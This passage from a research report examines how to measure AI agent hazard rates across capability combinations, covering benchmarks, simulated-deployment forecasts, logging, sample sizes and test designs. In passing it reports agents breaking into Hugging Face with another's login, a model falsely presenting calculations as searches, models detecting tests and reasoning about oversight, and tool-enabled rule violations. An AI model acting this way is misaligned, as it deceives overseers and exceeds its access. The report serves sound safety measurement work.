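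Whole kinds of work can also be nearly absent from a corpus. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used a language model to match a sample of the 72,342 tasks in 43 agent benchmarks to a US government classification of jobs. Two people checked 90 of the matches and agreed with the model about 90% of the time. Most of the benchmark tasks fell under computing and mathematics, which employs 7.6% of US workers. Management accounted for 1.4% of the matched tasks and legal work for 0.3%, although Wang and colleagues class 88% of management work and 70% of legal work as digital.

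An analyst who wanted a hazard rate for legal agents would have about 60 examples. Even if every benchmark recorded hazards, finding none in those 60 tasks would be consistent with a rate as high as about 5%. The benchmarks also include little work that involves dealing with other people, where one would expect an agent to send messages to outsiders. Another 27% of the tasks require only one skill, so they may be of little use for studying combinations.

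However, benchmarks full of programming may resemble current agent use better than they resemble US employment, since software accounts for about half of the tool calls in Anthropic's usage data. The mismatch with employment will matter more if agents spread into law and management faster than benchmarks expand to cover them.

Users can also change the mix after release. Suppose that in 5% of A's deployed sessions, the user has connected an extra server that turns A into B. B's sessions rise from 100 to 595 per 10,000, and its share of events rises from 9% to 39%. An analyst who reweighted the corpus using the configuration the vendor ships would still report 9%.

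### Rates that depend on the context

*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) reports how often agents made errors in simulated healthcare and finance work, by model and by context. The agents ran on real models, but the tasks were designed to make them fail, and Bousetouane warns against reading the figures as production failure rates. He works for the company that develops the test software.

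The experiment compared three models in two contexts. The poor context had weak instructions, loosely defined tools and few guardrails. The full context had better versions of all of these, along with more reference material and records of who was responsible for the agent. These are the percentages of turns with a defect, such as a tool error, an unsafe action or an unsupported claim:

| Model | Poor context | Full context |
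| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.4 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.0 | 0.8 |

The full context reduced defects for every model, but by very different factors, so the remaining defects were much more concentrated. The smallest model took a third of the turns in each context, but accounted for 50% of the defects in the poor context and 97% in the full one. These shares are by model, but the same formula applies to shares by capability combination. A researcher who measured rates in the poor context and reweighted them perfectly would still badly misjudge how concentrated defects are in the full context.

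The experiment can't show which improvement mattered, because the full context introduced them all together. It also tested only part of what this report means by deployment context. The domain made almost no difference, with defects in 41.6% of finance turns and 41.9% of healthcare turns, but that may be only because the same software wrote similar traps for both. Real banks and hospitals also differ in their users, data and oversight.

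Hazard rates also seem to depend on whether an agent can act. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B on the same prompts with and without working tools. The models broke operational rules only when they had tools, which is partly true by definition, since breaking such a rule meant taking an action. But once they had tools, the models also committed substantial numbers of violations on prompts they had refused in text. A corpus of text-only refusals would therefore be a poor source of hazard rates for agents.

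Missing credentials could raise or lower the rate of hazards. An agent without a login may fail harmlessly at a step that would have exposed private data in a real office. Or it may look for someone else's login, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

Oversight changes each combination's share of events only if it affects some combinations more than others. Suppose a firm requires human approval for actions that use B, and the approvers stop nine out of ten hazardous actions. B's rate falls from 10% to 1%, and its share of events in the deployment above falls from 9% to 1%. If the firm required approval for both combinations and the approvers were equally effective for each, the number of events would fall by 90%, but B's share would stay at 9%. Equal scrutiny is probably unusual, because firms tend to check riskier actions more carefully.

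Attackers cause a harder problem because they respond to defences. A ban on B prevents nearly all of its ten events if they are all accidents, but if they are attacks, some attackers may switch to A and raise its rate above the 1% that the analyst measured before the ban. A corpus with a fixed set of attacks can't show this shift. Even a few more attempts can change a rate considerably, as the retries in SkillAtlas did.

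Some differences in rates may come from the monitor that counts the hazards. Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *EMBGUARD*, tested models that judge whether a robot's next action is risky. The risk can depend on the scene. For example, watering a plant is normally safe but is dangerous if there is a power strip underneath. Qwen-3-VL-235B judged risk correctly in 71.3% of computer-generated scenes but only 49.5% of real ones, and most of the other models listed also did worse on real scenes. The real scenes came from a separate set of scenarios, so realism may not explain the whole drop. But if a monitor is less accurate in deployment, the measured rate can change even when the agent's behavior does not.

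### Forecasts checked against real use

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared simulated rates of misbehaviour with real ones. They took conversations between users and an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They used automated graders to measure the share of replies with a given kind of misbehaviour, and treated that share as a forecast of the rate after release. Once the new model was released, they applied the same graders to its real conversations. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

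Across 60 pairs of misbehaviour and model, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but they had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

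Williams and colleagues' worst forecast was for what they call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

They then separated two sources of error that correspond closely to the two factors in the share formula. To isolate the effect of the simulated environment, they had GPT-5.4 reply again to conversations from its own deployment. The model and the mix of conversations matched real use, so any remaining gap came from the environment. To isolate the effect of the mix, they compared these results with GPT-5.4's replies to conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment.

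The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated replies for the study and the software that served real users, and they say they have since fixed it.

In this study, the rates were harder to get right than the exposures, but that may not be true of the corpora described earlier. Successive versions of ChatGPT have similar users with similar requests, so the mix could not change much, while a designed corpus can easily overstate a combination's exposure by a factor of fifty, as with B. Using a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent ones raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The main study also left out coding agents and business customers, and its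 categories are kinds of misbehaviour, not capability combinations.

Rates may also differ because models can often tell when they are being tested. A detector built on GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of the model's trajectories from conventional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how people were overseeing it in 62% to 76% of samples from alignment tests, but in only 0.12% of real conversations. The simulated deployments were much closer to real use on both measures.

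This could bias a hazard rate in either direction. A model that recognises a test may behave better in order to pass. But Claude Mythos 5 stopped attacking when Anthropic's researchers gave it clear evidence that it was on the real internet, so in that case believing that nothing was real seems to have made the model more dangerous.

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because researchers can't run an unreleased agent on live systems to see what it damages. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate tool responses for about 120,000 coding trajectories from OpenAI employees. A second model then compared real and simulated trajectories in pairs and tried to identify the real one. With the basic simulator, it mistook the simulated trajectory for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator could also consult the original trajectory, the code, a database of past tool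 responses and read-only network services, that rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The original trajectory helps partly because it shows when a tool failed. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected failures often lead to misaligned behaviour, so a corpus whose simulated tools always work could miss some of the hazards that matter most. When GPT-5.4 reran its own internal trajectories with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. This is encouraging for simulated replies in coding, where the researchers had the full code for each trajectory. They caution that their results don't show how well the method works after a sudden change in what models can do, which would include a new kind of tool.

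### Does uneven training data make rare combinations less safe?

A training corpus might also affect how dangerous an agent is. If a combination appears in few training sessions, the agent might handle it badly in deployment, so its hazard rate there could be high.

There is some evidence that agents perform worse with unfamiliar tools. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen2.5-7B on 6,050 simple tasks involving places and calculations. One version learned by imitating worked examples and another by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. They then changed the tools, the tools' replies or the whole domain. One test kept a familiar tool's name but rewrote its description to forbid using it, so an agent that still called it was relying on the name it had learned.

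Both versions got worse under such changes. The imitating version tended to depend on memorised names and sequences of steps. The rewarded version was better at reading descriptions but worse at recognising when it couldn't complete a task. That weakness could matter for safety, because impossible tasks played a part in the Hugging Face breach. But Lv and colleagues measured task performance rather than harm.

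*Toolcompass* (2026) suggests one reason for poor transfer. After reinforcement learning on a fixed set of tools, a model's internal representations of tool calls were grouped mainly by application, not by what the tools did. An agent that has learned to delete files carefully in one application may therefore not do so in another, though nobody tested this.

An agent that handles a rare capability combination poorly isn't necessarily less safe. It may send a letter to the wrong person more often, but it may also fail to carry out an attacker's instructions. This is partly why the smaller planning model that Ahad and colleagues tested broke company policy less often. Safe behaviour can also transfer to unfamiliar tools. In *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a defence in one tool domain and report that attacks succeeded less than 7% of the time in eight others,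 although they didn't vary how much the training covered.

No experiment seems to isolate the effect of uneven training data on the safety of rare combinations. Researchers would have to train copies of one model on corpora that differ only in how often a combination appears, then compare the copies' hazard rates on that combination. Comparing rare and common combinations within a single model is not enough, because they can differ in more than frequency. For example, servers that need credentials are rare in TOUCAN because its makers removed them, and they are also the most likely to hold private data. If agents trained on TOUCAN caused more harm with those servers, we couldn't tell whether the cause was the lack of practice or the private data.

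## What data would settle the question?

Measuring how hazards are distributed across capability combinations in live use requires records of whole sessions, including the many in which nothing went wrong. The records must show what each agent could do, what it did and what happened.

### A record for each session

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list what investigators need to explain an incident: activity logs, documentation of the system, and information about its tools. Most of this would also help to measure hazard rates. For the office assistant, a record might look like this:

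| Field | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Capabilities granted | Read mail, open web pages, send mail, make payments |
| Capabilities used, in order | Read mail, open a web page, send mail |
| Context | Accounts department, live mailbox, open internet |
| Oversight | A person approves payments but not mail |
| Outcome | Agent sent a supplier's bank details to a stranger |
| Severity | One supplier affected, message can't be recalled |

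News reports usually leave out the capabilities that an agent held but didn't use. Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to list the actions that each tool allows and the data or services it reaches. They also want developers to record how the agent got access, such as by using the user's password or creating its own account. These records would show when an agent's combination of capabilities grows during a session. The order of use matters too, because an agent that opens a confidential file after sending its last message can't have leaked the file in that message.

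*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) adds that investigators may have to combine the logs of several agents. If one assistant reads mail and another sends messages, neither log alone shows that the pair can leak data.

Severity is harder to record. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar record for insurers, which links the customer, the task and the trajectory to the value of the exposed assets and the expected claimable loss. Losses measured in money can be added together, unlike ratings from 1 to 5. But a claimable loss depends on the contract. With a deductible of $10,000, a loss of $9,000 counts as zero, so the record should also describe the harm itself.

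Companies may delete safe sessions too early. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to keep inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. This helps with investigating violations but makes them look more common than they are. Suppose one session in 1,000 is a violation, and an analyst counts everything still on file after two years. The files hold 24 months of violations but only one month of other sessions, so the apparent rate is about 2.3% instead of 0.1%. A company could avoid this by keeping a random sample of ordinary sessions for just as long, or by keeping only the counts for each combination.

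### Who holds the data?

The model's developer sees the text and tool calls that pass through the model, but may not know which calls belong to the same session or whether an email the agent sent harmed anyone. The firm that deploys the agent knows its permissions and approval rules, and sometimes learns the outcome. Users may know the rest, such as which accounts they connected and what software is on their computers.

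Developers also have reasons not to share data. Ezell and colleagues point out that logs often contain personal or confidential information, that some customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing, and that uncertainty about liability can discourage firms from documenting incidents. Developers have little incentive to publish some of their findings.

Most of the calculations need only the coded fields, so the messages could stay with the firm. Even coded fields can identify someone, though. If only one hospital uses a certain combination, publishing that combination's hazard rate reveals how often the hospital had problems. Excluding small groups, as Anthropic did in its usage data, protects the hospital but hides the rare combinations. A regulator could perhaps analyse the full records in confidence and publish results for broader groups.

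### How many sessions are enough?

If a combination occurs in one session per 1,000, and one in 1,000 of those sessions is hazardous, a million sessions would yield one hazardous event on average, with a 37% chance of none. An analyst who instead sampled 30,000 sessions that all contain the combination could expect about 30 events. Seeing exactly 30 would put the true rate between about 0.7 and 1.4 per 1,000 of these sessions. Finding them would mean searching about 30 million sessions, but the analyst would only need to check the list of capabilities granted in each.

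Smaller samples can be falsely reassuring. If 3,000 sessions produce no events, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is still about 0.1%, which is the true rate in this example.

Comparing combinations takes more data. An analyst needs about 23,500 sessions of each combination to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 1 per 1,000 from a rate of 2 per 1,000 at the usual 5% significance level. Testing for an interaction between two capabilities requires four groups. If the rates are 1 per 1,000 with neither capability, 2 with either one alone and 4 with both, detecting the additive interaction takes about 70,000 sessions per group, or 280,000 in total.

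These figures assume that sessions are independent. If 30,000 sessions come from 300 customers with 100 sessions each, and the correlation between sessions of the same customer is 0.05, the sample carries about as much information as 5,000 independent sessions. Xu and colleagues describe a worse problem, in which a faulty model update causes losses for many customers at once, so adding customers doesn't average out the risk.

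Someone also has to decide which sessions were hazardous. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of safe sessions would raise about 300 false alarms in the sample of 30,000, ten times the number of real events. People would have to check the flagged sessions, and some unflagged ones to see what the monitor missed.

Learning which capabilities depend on one another may take even more data. *Safety is Non-Compositional* claims in its abstract that on the order of n²ᵏ/ε trajectories are enough, where n is the number of capabilities, k is the size of the largest group considered and ε is the tolerated error. For ten capabilities, groups of up to three and an error of 5%, this is 20 million trajectories times an unknown constant. But the paper describes the sample size as an open problem in its section on future research.

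### Logs, cases and experiments

Stratified sampling is one way to get enough sessions with rare combinations. The analyst sorts sessions by combination, reviews a set number from each group, and weights each group's rate by the group's share of all sessions. A simple random sample of 30,000 sessions would contain only about 30 with the combination in the example above, while a stratified sample can include every such session in the logs.

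The analyst should also sort by deployment context, to separate the effect of a payments tool from the effect of working in the accounts department. If everyone in accounts has the tool and nobody else does, even complete logs can't separate the two. In a similar argument about insurance, Xu and colleagues say that unrestricted general-purpose agents don't produce comparable records, and they would insure only agents with a defined role and limited permissions.

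A case-control comparison requires less reading. Suppose a monitor finds 200 hazardous sessions in a million, and the analyst picks 800 safe ones at random. If 40 sessions in each group had a certain capability combination, the odds of having it are 40 to 160 in the hazardous group and 40 to 760 in the safe group. The ratio of these odds is 4.75, which is close to the ratio of the hazard rates with and without the combination because hazards are rare. Since 5% of the sampled safe sessions had the combination, about 50,000 of the million sessions probably did, so its hazard rate is about 0.8 per 1,000.

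This comparison can mislead if some hazards are easier to notice than others. People notice deletions more readily than leaks, so capability combinations that allow deletions could seem more dangerous than those that allow leaks.

To find out whether the combination itself causes the hazard, researchers can run a factorial experiment, repeating the same tasks in a sandbox with different combinations of capabilities switched on and off. The three ingredients of the lethal trifecta give eight configurations, enough to calculate how all three interact. If the agent has an unrestricted command line, switching off the external channel means blocking the network connection as well as removing the mail tool.

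Rates measured in a sandbox may not hold in deployment, and a sandbox can't show how common each combination is there. It would therefore make sense to use the experiment to test for causes and the logs to measure exposure.

Suitable cases can also be scarce. Zhang and colleagues looked for failures that needed three updates to an agent's harness, but only 9 of the 637 candidate groups on one benchmark met their conditions, too few for a useful analysis.

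### Testing ten capabilities without 1,024 configurations

Ten on/off capabilities allow 1,024 configurations. A covering array is a much shorter list that still includes every setting of every group of a chosen size. For the trifecta, this list covers every setting of every pair:

| Configuration | Private data | Untrusted content | External channel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
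| 2 | On | On | Off |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | Off | On | On |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of settings. But no configuration has all three ingredients, so a tester who used this list would never see the theft. Finding it reliably requires an array that covers triples.

Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, tabulate the smallest possible arrays. For ten on/off capabilities, these are the sizes:

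| Group size covered | Fewest configurations |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 24 |
| 5 | Between 48 and 56 |
| 6 | Between 96 and 116 |
| 10 | 1,024 |

Twelve configurations are therefore enough to cover every triple, one fewer than in the earlier example from Kuhn and colleagues. Agents need repeated runs of each configuration. If an agent with a certain triple leaks data in 2% of runs, about 150 runs per configuration give a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak. That makes 1,800 runs for the twelve configurations, compared with about 154,000 for all 1,024.

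Many permissions have more than two settings. An operator might give an agent no access to mail, or let it read, draft or send messages. Ten permissions with four settings each have about a million configurations, but Kuhn and colleagues report that 151 tests cover every combination of settings for any three permissions. Randomly chosen tests would need to number over 900 to do the same.

A covering array is useful for finding hazards but less so for identifying their causes. If a configuration with five capabilities leaks data, any of its ten triples could be responsible, and the tester has to remove capabilities one at a time to find out which are necessary. If only one configuration contains a dangerous triple, a protective capability in that configuration, such as a tool that asks for approval, might also hide the hazard. Twelve configurations can't separate the effects of ten capabilities,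 45 pairs and 120 triples, which together with the baseline make 176 unknowns.

The tester must also be able to recognise a bad result. Kuhn and colleagues call this the oracle problem. Software can check whether a planted fake secret has left the sandbox, but it would have more trouble detecting that a polite message about a rescheduled meeting discloses a medical appointment.

### Removing a combination

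The most direct test of whether a ban would work is to remove one combination from live use and see what happens to the total number of hazardous events. Suppose researchers randomly assign firms to two groups, each with a million sessions, and one group blocks the combination. These are two possible results, with invented numbers:

| | Events with the combination | Other events | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
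| No block | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Block, hazard disappears | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Block, hazard moves | 0 | 190 | 190 |

If the hazard moves, 110 of the 120 events reappear under other combinations. The remaining difference of ten could easily be due to chance.

Events can move to other combinations because attackers find another route or because users do the same work with different tools. The researchers therefore need to count events under every combination, including events from agents that employees run without permission. They should also record how much work gets done, since a block that halves the number of sessions would probably reduce hazards even if the blocked combination were harmless.

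Attackers can also distort the comparison by switching to firms without the block. Events in the unblocked group would then rise, making the block look more effective than it is. Comparing each group with its record from before the trial might reveal this shift.

Old records can't substitute for such a trial. Xu and colleagues calculated from 1,000 recorded coding trajectories that targeted controls would reduce the average loss in the worst 5% of episodes by 72%. Users and attackers can't react to the controls in a recording, so the calculation can't show whether hazards would move.

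### What would count as concentration?

An analyst who searches hundreds of combinations for the worst few will find some that look bad by chance. To avoid this, the analyst can pick the worst combinations using half of the data and measure them in the other half. It also helps to set the criteria in advance. Here is one possible set, in which "the worst 5%" means the combinations with the highest rates that together make up 5% of sessions:

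| Conclusion | Logs | Sandbox | Removal from live use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concentration | The worst 5% account for at least half of events | Adding the combination raises the rate sharply | Total falls by most of the combination's share |
| Even spread | The worst 5% account for less than 10% of events, and no few combinations dominate use | Rates are similar | Removing any one combination has little effect |
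| Only uneven exposure | A few combinations account for most events and a similar share of sessions | Rates are similar | Total falls if the work stops, but not if it moves to other combinations |

The thresholds are a matter of judgement. If 5% of sessions produce half of the events, their hazard rate is 19 times that of the other sessions. If they produce 10% of the events, their rate is about twice that of the others. For results in between, the analyst should report the figures without claiming either concentration or an even spread.

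A high rate in the logs could still have another explanation. If the rate is no longer high when the analyst compares agents in the same department, the context is probably responsible. If one capability alone produces the same rate in the sandbox, the hazard is concentrated in that capability, not in a combination.

### Spera's proposed live study

*Safety is Non-Compositional* proposes a live study and calls it the most important near-term direction for research. Spera would apply the framework to a working agent system, with independent labelling of which capabilities depend on one another. A gate would check each session before the agent acts, and the study would measure the fraction of sessions in which the gate fires and the delay it adds.

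The first measure would be useful because it would show how often agents in real use come close to a combination that the framework classifies as unsafe. But the proposal includes no measure of harm. If the gate fires in 5% of sessions, we wouldn't know whether those sessions would have caused harm, particularly if the gate stops them, or how many hazards occur in the other 95%.

The study could be more informative if, in a random half of sessions, the gate recorded its decisions without enforcing them, while the firm's existing safeguards stayed in place. Reviewers would then judge the outcomes of both flagged and unflagged sessions. A firm would reasonably refuse to do this where an error could be severe, so the most dangerous combinations would still need to be tested in a sandbox.

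The choice of system also matters. In a companion paper on customer service, Spera analyses a telecoms deployment with just two minimal unsafe sets. In a live study of that deployment, every correct alarm from the gate would involve one of the two. The alarms would look highly concentrated, but only because of the rules and forbidden results the analyst had written down. Spera also has a commercial interest in the outcome, since a provisional patent covers the methods.

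### What do organizations collect now?

Several organizations collect some of the data needed. Anthropic's usage study can't link tool calls into sessions, and Anthropic's search of past transcripts covered only one kind of hazard. OpenAI's researchers came closer to measuring real hazard rates by grading ordinary ChatGPT conversations, including harmless ones, but they sorted the results by type of misbehaviour and left out most agents.

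Stein, at the UK's AI Security Institute, tracks which tools developers publish and people download, but not whether agents call them. The work included a trial with the UK government's financial authorities to monitor tools for financial transactions. Stein also recommends monitoring which tools are available to agents and whether critical organizations use them. This monitoring would fill in part of the "capabilities granted" field for some of the riskiest settings, but it would not record outcomes.

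Regulators are more likely to receive reports of harm than records of safe sessions. Ezell and colleagues note that the EU AI Act requires developers of systems that pose a systemic risk to report serious incidents, and that under a 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice, those reports would include the chain of events and a root cause analysis. Such reports could show which capabilities were involved, but they can't give a hazard rate without data on safe sessions. Insurers may eventually have data on both harm and safe use, because they know how many customers they cover and which ones make claims, but Xu and colleagues say that no histories of settled claims involving AI agents exist yet.

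None of these collections links the full set of granted capabilities to outcomes in both safe and hazardous sessions. Developers may have fuller records that they haven't published. Anthropic can follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, so a stratified sample of them seems feasible. But we would learn little from it about agents that do work other than writing software.
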